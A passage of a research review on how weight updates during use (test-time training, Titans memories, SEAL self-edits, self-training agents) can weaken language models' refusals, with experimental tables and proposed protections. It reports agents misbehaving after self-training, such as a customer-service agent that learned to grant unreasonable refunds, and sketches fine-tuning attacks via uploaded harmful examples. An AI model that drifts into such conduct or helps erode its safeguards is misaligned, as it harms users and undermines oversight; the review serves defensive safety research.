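Checking the model's activations as well as its answers might help. Elcock and colleagues measured how far apart a model's average activations were for harmful and harmless prompts. Changes in this distance correlated at 0.81 with changes in refusal behaviour. In their supervised runs, activations sometimes kept moving away from those of the original model even as behaviour partly recovered, so testing answers alone would have overstated the recovery.

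Whether anyone tests the model again depends on the operator rather than on the update method. The Oxford essay predicts that continual learning is some way off for the most advanced models. Retesting is more likely to be missed at a small company that trains its own persistent adapter and has nobody assigned to test it.

### Four hard cases

A discarded adapter, such as the one Akyürek and colleagues train for each ARC puzzle, can override a disposition but not overwrite it. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly, so the change can affect the answer the adapter helps produce but not later users. On ARC this hardly matters, because the answer is a coloured grid. But if a service offered the same procedure for text and let users upload the solved examples, someone could upload harmful questions with full answers and turn the procedure into a fine-tuning attack. The ARC procedure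 takes 126 training steps for a three-example puzzle, whereas Qi, Panda and colleagues needed six for their attack.

A Titans memory leaves the slow weights unchanged, but that isn't enough to protect a disposition, because the work on the refusal direction shows that changing a model's activations can disable refusals. To do this, the memory's output would have to cancel the relevant activations at the right moment, and its key-value loss doesn't specifically favour that result. A developer could also run the memory during safety training, as with TTT-E2E.

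It is also unclear whether a change caused by a Titans memory counts as overriding the safety disposition or as an effect of context. In the memory-as-context variant, attention processes the retrieved material much as it would extra text, while in the memory-as-gate variant the memory acts more like an adapter. To check whether the memory caused the change in either variant, the operator can reset it, keep the recent text in the attention window and repeat the request. If the model refuses again, the memory was responsible.

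TTT-E2E updates ordinary feed-forward layers, so in a safety-trained version, the updated weights might include some that help produce refusals. The updates cover only the last quarter of the blocks, whereas Arditi and colleagues edited matrices throughout the model. Earlier layers could therefore still represent a request as harmful, but the updated layers are closest to the output and could still change the response. The operator can restore the starting weights after each document, but a long document can produce over a hundred updates before that reset.

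Whether the updates overwrite a safety disposition depends largely on what the document contains. Shallow safety training mostly affects how the model starts its answer to a harmful request. A long transcript of harmful questions and compliant answers trains the model on many such openings, while a novel contains few. The model also trains on its own output, so if it began to comply at length, later updates could strengthen that tendency before the reset.

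A permanently merged self-edit fits the argument best. SEAL normally discards its trial adapters, but an operator could add one to the original weights and save only the sum. Every user would then get the changed model, though the reward would have been based only on its answers to questions about the passage. The main uncertainty is how much each edit would weaken refusals. If each edit lowered the log-odds of refusal by 0.01, 400 edits would reduce the refusal rate from 98% to 47%.

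Whether an operator can undo a merged edit depends partly on what they have saved. They can recover the original model from a copy of its weights, or by subtracting every adapter added to them. Without either the copy or the adapters, they can only train the model to refuse again. Removing one suspicious edit from the middle of a long series is risky because the model wrote and trained on the later edits with that one in place, so the resulting combination of weights would be untested.

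## What experiments have measured about safety after updates

Few researchers have compared models' compliance with harmful requests before and after updates made during use. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tested seven open chat models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Most of the experiments involve an attacker, but in one the model trains only on the request it is about to answer.

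### Training on the request before answering it

In this experiment, the model took 1, 2, 5 or 10 gradient steps to lower its next-token loss on a user's request, answered the request, and then returned to its original weights. Hu, Zhang and colleagues used the same loss, which requires no answers in the training data, to adapt a model to a new subject. Each model answered 50 harmful requests ten times each. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer when the steps changed a LoRA adapter.

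| Model | Before | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Average | 4% | 13% | 10% | 7% | 6% |

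Antonelli and colleagues report that the average rate rose from 4% to 17%. The 17% is the average of each model's highest rate across the four step counts. An operator would have to choose one step count in advance, and for any one choice the average is between 6% and 13%. Picking the highest of four noisy measurements also inflates the result a little, even for a model the updates don't affect. For single answers, the average rate rose from 1.2% to 8.0%, again at each model's worst step count.

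Each of the 50 requests accounts for two percentage points, so the rise from 4% to 8% for Llama 3 70B comes from two extra requests and could easily be chance. Qwen2.5 7B went from one request to 19, which chance can't plausibly explain. The team repeated the test with 100 requests from another collection, JailbreakBench, and the average rose from 5% to between 9% and 20%, depending on the number of steps. The effect therefore seems real for several of the smaller models. Updating all the weights instead of an adapter made little difference. At each method's worst step count, the five smaller models averaged 20% with all the weights updated and 22% with LoRA.

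The three Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters were at their worst after one step and mostly recovered with more training, whereas Llama 3 8B got worse only after the second step. One possible reason for the recovery is that a model trained repeatedly on one short text begins to produce broken answers, which the scoring counts as safe. Refusals of harmless requests also suggest that the recovery was incomplete. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics as its harmful ones, and the original Llama 3 8B wrongly refused 30% of them. After ten steps it refused only 17%, although its compliance with the 50 harmful requests was back at 2%.

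Antonelli and colleagues conclude from such figures that updates make a model more compliant in general, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This fits most of their models, but not Qwen2.5 7B after one step, when harmful compliance rose the most and refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 2.4% to 6.8%.

The automated judge also misclassified broken answers as harmful. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 answers from updated models that repeated the prompt, turned into gibberish or left the blanks in a template unfilled. They added these to 300 answers that people had already labelled. The judge classed all 50 as harmful, so its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. They say this overstates harmful compliance by up to 13 points, but the size of the error depends on how many broken answers the test contains. The rates in the table don't include this error, because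 the team counted an answer as harmful only if a second check found that it had real content. With that check, the judge's accuracy on the extended set was 92%.

The two largest models barely changed. Size may give some protection, but the team reused training settings from smaller models without tuning them, and a different learning rate might have changed the largest models more. The researchers also ran the experiment on Tinker, the commercial training service, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave no harmful answers after 5 or 10 steps. The smaller Qwen3 8B gave none either, so that result doesn't show that larger models are safer.

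The model in this experiment trains on text that is itself a harmful request, so the training data can hardly be called harmless. The experiment is relevant to a service that trains on every prompt, because such a service would also train on harmful ones. It is a poor guide to what happens after a model trains on a novel or a company's code.

### Harmless text during a conversation

A better test of updates on harmless text comes from the control sessions in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on a chat service that updates an adapter after each user message and keeps it until the session ends. The researchers gave four chat models 100 conversations that each led up to a harmful request. In the control sessions, the software took a gradient step after each of the first 11 replies, using either a harmless question on the same topic or an unrelated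 instruction from the Alpaca dataset. For comparison, the researchers ran the same conversations with a frozen copy of each model.

The table shows how often at least one of ten answers to the final request was harmful.

| Model | Frozen | Harmless text, same topic | Harmless text, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 66% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20% | 30% | 21% |
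| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 19% | 14% | 28% |
| Average | 44% | 44% | 44% |

The rates with frozen weights are high because the conversations alone make the models less likely to refuse. Harmless updates did not change the rates on average. Individual models' rates rose or fell by up to 11 points, about what chance could produce with 100 requests.

This seems to conflict with Qi, Zeng and colleagues' finding that one pass through Alpaca weakened refusals. But that pass took hundreds of gradient steps and included the answers to the instructions, whereas the chat models took at most 11 steps and trained only on the users' messages. A short session of harmless updates is probably safe for models like these. We can't conclude much from this result about an adapter that an operator keeps for months.

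Deliberate misuse has a much larger effect. Antonelli and colleagues found that when an attacker could influence the training data, their models complied at least once with an average of about 95% of harmful requests. Feng and colleagues found that updating a model on a hostile user's messages raised its compliance with harmful requests by an average of 13 percentage points, compared with a frozen model in the same conversations.

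### Majority voting on mathematics and mixed tasks

TTRL, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, normally trains on many prompts. Khattar and colleagues ran it on five chat models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, using competition problems from the AMC mathematics set. Before and after training, they tested the models on three collections of jailbreak prompts, which wrap harmful requests in wording meant to get past refusals.

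The researchers compared three kinds of training data: mathematics alone, mathematics mixed with 50 harmless instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset, and mathematics mixed with jailbreak prompts. The mixed runs lasted 350 steps instead of 250 so that all the models trained on about the same amount of mathematics. The table shows the harmful-compliance rate on one collection, JailbreakV-28k. The jailbreak prompts used for training in the last column also came from this collection, but the researchers kept them separate from the test prompts.

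| Model | Before | Mathematics alone | With harmless instructions | With jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% | 24% | 38% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% | 21% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% | 7% | 22% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–5% | 4% | 20% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 1% | 3% | 1% |

Training on mathematics alone left safety mostly unchanged. Across five models and three prompt collections, 14 of the 15 harmful compliance rates changed by six percentage points or less. The other rate, for Llama 3.2 3B on WildJailbreak, fell from 35% to 5%. Khattar and colleagues don't explain this drop.

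Small differences in these results mean little, because compliance rates before any update varied between experiments. On a collection of prompts originally tuned to jailbreak Llama 3 8B, the unmodified Llama 3.2 1B complied with 0% in one experiment and 18% in another. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the experiments could have used different selections of test prompts.

### Why harmless instructions increased compliance

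Mixing in harmless instructions raised compliance with harmful instructions in all five models, by 2 to 16 points. Khattar and colleagues suggest that this training rewards a model for following instructions, which makes it more likely to follow harmful ones too. Their explanation fits what Qi, Zeng and colleagues found with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data.

The experiment doesn't test that explanation, though, and the reward doesn't fit it well. For an open-ended instruction, TTRL rewards an answer if it ends in the same way as most of the others, whether or not it is good. TTRL also scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt, so if all 32 comply, none gets extra credit for complying. The rise in compliance may therefore be a side effect of other changes to the same weights.

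Whatever the cause, this is the study's most worrying result for ordinary use. The jailbreak prompts appeared only in the tests, and nobody was trying to manipulate the training. A real assistant also receives a mix of calculations and everyday instructions, which is closer to this experiment than to mathematics alone.

### Why jailbreak prompts in the training data often increased refusals

After training on jailbreak prompts, harmful compliance fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt collection, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Khattar and colleagues explain this as amplification, since the more common response usually wins the vote and earns the reward.

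Amplification fits the results well in the 12 combinations where the model initially complied less than half the time, since compliance rose in none of them. It fits less well in the three where the model initially complied more than half the time, all of which used the prompts tuned to break Llama 3 8B. Compliance rose from 82% to 94% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, but it barely changed for Llama 3 8B, from 90% to 88%, and fell from 74% to zero for Qwen2.5 0.5B.

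The way TTRL counts votes could explain that last result. It counts them using a short label for each answer, which in these experiments was the final token. That works for mathematics problems, where the answer often ends in a number. Refusals also tend to end alike, because models use the same few stock phrases, whereas harmful answers end in many different ways.

Suppose a model answers a harmful request ten times, complying in six answers and refusing in four. The refusals all end with the word "that", as in "I can't help with that", while the harmful answers end with six different words, so "that" becomes the label with four votes. Each refusal gets a reward of 1 and each harmful answer gets 0, for an average of 0.4. Refusals are 0.6 above this average and harmful answers are 0.4 below it, so the update makes refusal more likely even though the model complied most of the time.

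Khattar and colleagues use the similar endings to explain why the shift towards refusal was generally stronger than the shift towards compliance. They don't apply this explanation to Qwen2.5 0.5B, but it would explain how a model that complied three times out of four learned to refuse every time. It also means that the outcome depends partly on how the software labels answers without a number. In preliminary runs, the researchers gave all such answers the same empty label, and the shift towards refusal became stronger in some cases but not in others. If the answers to a harmful request all ended with the same line, they could push a model towards compliance.

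### The cost in mathematics

The mixed training also made the models worse at mathematics than training on mathematics alone. Qwen2.5 1.5B kept most of its improvement. Its accuracy rose from 24.0% to 37.7% after training on mathematics alone, and to between 32.3% and 36.0% with jailbreak prompts mixed in. But the Llama models finished below their starting accuracy in eight of their nine mixed runs, though sometimes only slightly. Llama 3 8B rose from 6.5% to 14.0% with mathematics alone, but fell to zero when the training included the prompts tuned to break it.

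Judging from the training logs, the reason may be that the models had begun to reuse the same phrases whatever the question was. Llama 3.2 1B often wrote, "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0", even when it wasn't. Majority voting rewards any answer that is easy to repeat, and with refusals in the mixture, the models learned to give stock responses to mathematics problems as well.

The fall in harmful compliance therefore does not show that the models became safer. The study measured harmful compliance and mathematical accuracy, but not how often the models refused harmless requests. The collapse in mathematical accuracy suggests that at least some of the extra refusals came from damage to the models.

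### Agents that train on tasks they set themselves

In TTRL, the questions come from outside the model. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested systems that also produce their own training tasks. Of the systems whose safety these studies measured, these are the most similar to SEAL.

They compared published models with the versions they were trained from:

- Absolute-Zero has a single model invent programming tasks and then solve them. Shao and colleagues tested versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters.
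- AgentGen creates simulated environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on them. Its model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.
- SEAgent operates a computer, identifies the steps that caused its recent failures, and sets itself new tasks to practise them. Its model has seven billion parameters.

Every Absolute-Zero and AgentGen model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after self-training. The seven-billion-parameter Absolute-Zero model built on a base model gave safe responses to 59.5% of harmful requests after self-training, a drop of more than three percentage points. Shao and colleagues also repeated Absolute-Zero's training for 200 steps, tested the model every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. They note that the decline happened even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

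The Absolute-Zero results are weaker evidence about safety training than they appear, because the runs started from base models and models specialised for code, not from chat assistants that had learned to refuse. A base model can avoid a harmful answer, for instance by continuing the text in another direction. Training it to complete tasks may make it more likely to do what the prompt asks, which would raise harmful compliance without erasing any safety disposition.

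AgentGen and SEAgent are more informative because their starting models had gone through further training. In the examples that Shao and colleagues show, the original SEAgent model explicitly refused harmful instructions and avoided clicking on phishing sites, but after self-training it carried out the instructions and clicked. Its rate of unsafe intentions, as judged by GPT-4o, rose in most categories of risk. AgentGen's decline shows that a model with 70 billion parameters can become less safe, even though Llama 3 70B barely changed after ten steps on a prompt. The two results are compatible because AgentGen's training was far more extensive and its safety test covered an agent's actions instead of its answers to direct requests.

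None of this training happened while people were using the models. The experiments are evidence about what happens when a model practises its own tasks for a long time and is rewarded for success. An agent with a persistent adapter could eventually accumulate a similar amount of training.

### Notes in the context can do as much damage

Shao and colleagues also tested agents that learn without changing any weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised strategies from earlier programming tasks and kept the summaries in its context. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% without the summaries to 54.4% with them, and the share of requests it fulfilled harmfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

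That is a larger change than most of the harmless weight updates produced. A tester who doesn't compare the agent with a frozen copy that has the same notes could attribute harm caused by the agent's context to its adapter.

The notes can also change behaviour more suddenly than self-training did. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent stayed safe for about 50 rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, it approved an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began granting refunds freely, and its safety score fell sharply.

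### Supervised and reinforcement updates

The results so far come from different models, tests and training methods, so they don't show how much the method itself matters. Elcock and colleagues trained the same chat models on the same problems using either supervised training or reinforcement learning. Supervised training changed the models' scores about three times as much on average.

The changes varied widely around the averages. Four models were each scored on 15 traits, giving 60 scores. With supervised training, 18 scores moved by clearly more than five percentage points. The largest fall was 26 points and the largest rise was 18 points. The traits that changed most included refusals, truthfulness and answers to questions about power and shutdown. With reinforcement learning, only three scores moved by clearly more than five points, all in Llama 3.1 8B. That model got better at resisting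 jailbreaks and rejecting stereotypes, but it made up facts much more often.

Stopping supervised training early would probably not avoid the problem, because much of the change had already happened by the time a model had learned the task. Qwen2.5-3B's score for following formatting instructions fell 7.4 points by the first check during mathematics training and 11.8 points by the end. Sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes, sometimes increased early in training and then partly declined.

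The supervised and reinforcement runs differed in more than their training method. The supervised runs used learning rates two to four times higher and took about twice as many steps, while the reinforcement runs included a small KL penalty. Elcock and colleagues ran each setting only once.

The penalty is probably not the main reason for the difference. When Elcock and colleagues added a penalty ten times larger to supervised training, the average change fell only from 4.7 to 4.3 points, although a penalty of the same size may have a different effect in the two kinds of training. Khattar and colleagues used no penalty, and their reinforcement learning on mathematics alone still left most safety scores unchanged. Their learning rate was very low, so the size of the steps may matter more than the penalty. The difference may also arise because reinforcement learning trains a model on answers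 it already tends to give, while supervised training makes it imitate solutions written by someone else.

However, reinforcement learning is not always safe. TTRL increased compliance with harmful requests when its training data included everyday instructions, and Absolute-Zero's models became less safe even though their rewards came from solving programming tasks. The mathematics results apply to tasks where a model has nothing to refuse and the answer has a fixed form.

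### Titans memories, TTT-E2E and SEAL

None of these five studies tested the safety of a Titans-type memory, TTT-E2E or SEAL. Feng and colleagues reviewed earlier work on the safety of test-time training in language models and named only the papers by Khattar and colleagues and by Antonelli and colleagues. The existing measurements are therefore indirect evidence about the safety of these three methods, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

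TTT-E2E trains on incoming text with the next-token loss, as the chat models in the control sessions did. Those models took at most 11 steps on short harmless messages, while TTT-E2E takes 128 steps on a text of 128,000 tokens and starts from weights prepared for such updates. That preparation could make the updates less damaging to refusals, or it could make the weights respond more strongly to whatever the text contains. The control sessions reduce the concern about harmless documents, but they can't rule out damage after more than ten times as many updates.

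SEAL's inner update is supervised training, the kind that changed more traits in the comparison by Elcock and colleagues. Merging many edits would also partly resemble Absolute-Zero's long self-training. But neither study measured an update as small as a single self-edit. SEAL would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could merge a series of self-edits into the small chat model that Zweiger and colleagues used for ARC, and send it the same few hundred harmful and harmless requests after each merge.

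A Titans memory differs most from what these experiments tested. The updates they measured all changed a model's ordinary weights or an adapter added to them, usually to make certain text or answers more likely, while a Titans memory changes only its own weights. Behrouz and colleagues trained their Titans models to predict web text, so a test would first need a version trained to refuse harmful requests. Researchers could then fill its memory with a long harmless document, send it harmful requests, reset the memory, and send the same requests again.

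## Protections that have been proposed and tested

Most proposed protections come from research on ordinary fine-tuning. Nearly all target one premise of the argument that updates during use could overwrite a safety disposition.

| Protection | Premise it targets | Main cost | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting the weights | The change lasts | Lasting learning | During use |
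| Keeping parameters fixed | Updates change or bypass the disposition | Less room to learn | Fine-tuning and during use |
| Penalties for moving away from the original | The loss doesn't protect the disposition | Memory, and slower learning if the penalty is strong | Fine-tuning |
| Safety examples in the updates | The loss doesn't protect the disposition | More refusals of harmless requests | Fine-tuning |
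| Screening the training text | Updates change or bypass the disposition | Extra computation and lost information | Fine-tuning |
| Checks on the changed model | Nobody retests it | Time after every update | One check during use, others on finished models |
| A safety term in the outer loop | The loss doesn't protect the disposition | More expensive training | Related methods in fine-tuning |
| Adjusting the prompt's embeddings | None, since it corrects the answer | Several extra answers per request | During use, with fixed weights |

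### Resetting the weights

Resetting the weights happens after the model answers, so it protects the next user but not the current one. When Antonelli and colleagues tested several small models, harmful compliance rose even though they restored the original weights after every request.

How much an operator loses by resetting the weights depends on the task. On ARC puzzles and in the experiment with 100 books, starting afresh gave better results than carrying the updates over. For an agent that is meant to improve from one task to the next, a reset defeats the purpose of updating the weights. A compromise is to return to the last copy that passed its tests. An operator who tests an adapter daily would then lose at most a day's learning after a failure.

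### Keeping parameters fixed

LoRA can change a model's behaviour even though it leaves every original weight unchanged. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then complied with 97–98% of the cybersecurity requests in HarmBench.

The adapted models still held the information they needed to refuse. Tian's team trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the late layers, a classifier ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 97% of the time, about as often as before the harmful training. This shows that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, but it doesn't prove that the original refusal mechanism was intact, because the researchers trained a new classifier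 for each version of a model.

The fixed second MLP in TTT-E2E has the same limitation. The more dependable benefit of fixed weights is that they allow an exact reset.

### Penalties that hold the model near the original

Goel and colleagues adjust the strength of a KL penalty to the apparent risk of each batch of training data. For a risk score s between 0 and 1, they minimise

(1 − β) × task loss + β × KL penalty, with β = 0.1 + 0.8s

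For a harmless batch (a score of 0), the task loss has a weight of 0.9 and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, and for a clearly harmful batch these weights are swapped. The score comes either from a small classifier that reads the original model's activations before it answers, or from another language model that grades the answers.

On purely harmful data, a fixed penalty weight of 0.9 worked about as well as the adaptive version. Harmful compliance was 9.3% with the fixed weight and 9.1% with the adaptive one for Qwen2.5 3B, and 6.7% with both for Llama 3.2 3B. A fixed weight of 0.1 left the rate above 89%. Adjusting the weight avoids a strong penalty on harmless data. When harmful examples made up 1–9% of an otherwise ordinary dataset, harmful compliance reached 63–95% without protection and 1–9% with the adaptive penalty, and the models followed ordinary instructions about equally well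 either way.

The protections have weaker results when the training data is harmless, which is the more important case for everyday use. The table gives the rate of compliance with harmful requests before and after training on school mathematics.

| Model | Before | Ordinary training | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 29.0% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 12.3% | 2.7% |
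| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.0% | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.7% | 14.0% | 13.3% |

The penalty protected both Llama models but did little for the other three, probably because mathematics problems get a low risk score. The penalty therefore stays weak even though training on these problems weakens refusals.

The version with the activation classifier took no longer than ordinary training but doubled peak memory use. Saving the original model's outputs in advance reduced the extra memory to 25%. A system that learns from text it receives during use can't save those outputs in advance, so it would need an extra pass through the original model for each batch.

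### Mixing safety examples into the updates

A penalty can also apply to a separate set of safety examples mixed into every round of training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as a form of forgetting and takes this method from research on continual learning.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways of using safety examples. They trained chat models on Python code, German news summaries and science questions, one task after another. They added the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 training examples. Of the 500, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. One method trains the model to write the supplied answers. The other trains it to match the scores the original model gave to every possible next token at each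 point in those answers.

The table shows compliance with harmful requests and refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, averaged over three task orders.

| Version | Mistral 7B: harmful compliance | Mistral 7B: harmless refused | Llama 3 8B: harmful compliance | Llama 3 8B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No safety examples | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
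| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on supplied answers almost eliminated harmful compliance, but it made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless requests. Matching the original model kept both models close to their original behaviour. This is useful if the developer is satisfied with that behaviour, but it was a poor result for Mistral, which already complied with half of the harmful requests.

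Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only those scores would miss the extra refusals. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless safety examples helped somewhat. In two task orders on Mistral, with both methods combined, it reduced refusals of harmless requests by 11 to 15 points and raised compliance with harmful requests by 1 to 6 points.

Tian and colleagues' method, SAFEHOLD, uses only eight safety examples. It keeps the model's prediction for the first token of a response close to that of a frozen copy. It also trains the model on complete refusals, which is necessary because a refusal can break down after it begins. In one fine-tuned model, 68 requests had an initial refusal probability between 60% and 90%, and 52 of them still led to harmful content.

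SAFEHOLD reduced harmful compliance by an average of 72 percentage points, and the protected models refused only 2.7% of the harmless requests in the XSTest test, compared with 28% for Mistral after training on the supplied answers. The comparison overstates SAFEHOLD's advantage, because its models were also training on harmful data, which made them more likely to comply. The same safety examples might cause more refusals if an operator added them to harmless updates.

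These experiments all used ordinary fine-tuning. TTT-E2E could include a safety example in each batch, since it already trains on next-token loss. A Titans memory would be harder to protect this way, because its key-value loss doesn't measure whether the model gives the right answer.

### Screening text before the model learns from it

An operator can also leave out training text that is likely to do damage. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) select training examples by the size of their gradients. If two gradients overlap equally with the refusal gradient, the larger one does more damage. In their data, large gradients came mainly from tasks that required much shorter answers than the model usually gives.

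Their main method trains on the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. They tested it on four harmless datasets in sequence and averaged the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests over the stages of training.

| Protection | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
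| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC, a penalty on changing important weights | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA, separate directions for each task's adapter | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Choosing the smallest gradients was safest but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with choosing those near the median. For Llama, random selection gave almost half the improvement of median selection. The rates also varied widely between training stages, so the ranking of the best few methods is uncertain.

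The KL penalty barely helped here, although a strong one worked well for Goel and colleagues. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference, but the two teams also used different training data.

Median selection requires 51% more computation, and this study did not apply it while a model was in use. It would also be a poor fit for Titans, because it could remove the surprising text that the memory is designed to store.

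Filtering text by subject would miss some of the data that weakens refusals. Tian and colleagues found that general harmful data weakened refusals of malicious coding requests more than harmful data about code did. Even a filter that removed all harmful text would let through the harmless text that has weakened refusals in some experiments.

### Checking the changed model

Antonelli and colleagues tested a check on test-time training itself. The operator keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening words of a compliant answer, and measures the perplexity of those words before and after an update. If they have become much less surprising to the model, the operator flags the update. The size of the change is

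d = average fall in perplexity / standard deviation of the falls

If perplexity fell by 3 on average with a standard deviation of 4, d would be 0.75. The researchers set a separate threshold for each of four models and tested the thresholds on updates they hadn't used for calibration. The check flagged every update on harmful examples and at most 2% of updates on ordinary instructions or mathematics.

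An operator could run this check before the model answers and discard a suspicious update, which would cover the gap left by a reset. But the experiment tested only whether the check could identify harmful training data. Antonelli's team counted every update on harmless data as safe, without testing whether any had weakened refusals. They also left testing against deliberate evasion for later work.

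Sending harmful requests to the changed model is a more direct test, but detecting a small change requires many requests. If the model were tested on different random samples before and after the change, detecting a rise in harmful compliance from 5% to 7% with 80% probability would require about 2,200 requests in each sample.

Reading activations is faster. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, presents a scanner that takes 10 to 40 seconds per model. It uses pairs of similar prompts, such as a question about building an explosive device and one about building a birdhouse. The scanner finds the direction in the activations that separates the two groups, then measures

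separation = (harmful average − harmless average) / pooled standard deviation

A model passes if the separation is above 3.5, and a separation below 2 suggests that safety training is missing. A second stage compares the direction with that of a trusted copy and requires a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This stage would suit test-time training because the operator has the original model for comparison.

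The scanner is not accurate enough to rely on alone. In cross-validation, the separation thresholds classified 10 of 14 released models correctly. One modified model had a separation of 5.45 and a largely unchanged direction, yet complied with 97% of harmful requests. Messenger concludes that activations alone can't detect this kind of modification. The study didn't include models that changed during use.

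After three tasks in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, the unprotected Mistral model's refusal direction had a similarity of 0.74 to the original, and the model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests. The model trained on supplied answers had a similarity of 0.72 but complied with only 1.0%. A limit of 0.8 would flag both models. An activation check can therefore detect a change, but the operator still needs to examine the model's answers to find out whether it has become less safe.

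### Drift limits, update logs and separate components

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes rules for models that keep learning after release, and acknowledges that none of them is fully developed:

- Drift limits would require a new evaluation when a model moves too far from the version that evaluators tested.
- Update logs would record what the model learned, so that investigators could trace a change in behaviour.
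- Separate components would keep the parts that encode safety stable while other parts learn.
- Continuous certification would replace one-off approval with monitoring that regulators can follow in real time.

A drift limit needs a measure of distance that tracks safety, and the Mistral results suggest that similarity of the refusal direction doesn't. A limit on changes in the model's answers would be more meaningful but slower to check. Logs would help an operator choose which earlier copy to restore, but they don't prevent harm, and keeping them means storing conversations that could be private.

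Separating a model's stable components from its learning ones is the hardest proposal to implement. The separation LoRA provides is not enough, so a useful design would also have to limit how the learning part can affect the stable part's output.

The Oxford essay also suggests monitoring, after every batch of updates, the internal features that implement refusal. This might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. It notes that current interpretability methods assume a fixed model, so researchers would first need reliable ways to follow a feature as the weights change.

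### Adding safety to the outer loop

Models such as TTT-E2E offer another opportunity, because their developers already train the starting weights for the updates that will follow. A developer could add a safety term to that training:

L_total(W₀) = L(W₀) + λ S(W_end)

L is the usual prediction loss, W_end is the weights after the model has read a practice text, and λ sets the importance of safety. S measures how badly the updated model responds to a set of harmful and harmless requests. Including both kinds prevents the model from lowering S by refusing everything.

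Suppose two sets of starting weights both refuse a harmful request 98% of the time. After updating on a practice document, the first refuses 47% of the time and the second 95%. If S is the negative logarithm of the refusal probability, both score 0.02 before the updates, so ordinary safety training would rate them equally. After the updates they score 0.76 and 0.05, so the outer loop would favour the second.

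The safety term would make training take more computation, and it would protect the model only to the extent that the practice texts resemble the texts users later supply.

Tandon and colleagues did not include a safety term when they trained TTT-E2E, but researchers have tried related ideas for ordinary fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues describe Vaccine, which disturbs a model's internal representations during safety training to teach it to stay safe despite such changes. In their tests, models trained with Vaccine still complied with 86–89% of harmful requests after training on 300 harmful examples, compared with about 97% for unprotected models. This result is only weak evidence about a safety term in the outer loop, because the test is extreme and Vaccine prepares a model for artificial disturbances rather than actual gradient updates. Antonelli and colleagues describe keeping a model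 aligned during test-time updates as an open challenge.

### Optimising for safety during use

Optimisation during use can also make answers safer. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjust the embeddings of the user's prompt, the vectors that represent its tokens, and leave the model's weights unchanged. They do this to minimise a harmfulness score, which is the highest of the 13 category ratings that OpenAI's moderation service gives the model's answer.

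The method adds small random changes to the embeddings, generates an answer for each version, and compares the scores, so it doesn't need gradients from inside the model. If one change lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6 and another raises it to 0.9, the next step moves towards the first and away from the second. A limit keeps the embeddings close to the original prompt. The process stops when the score falls below 0.1, or after ten steps.

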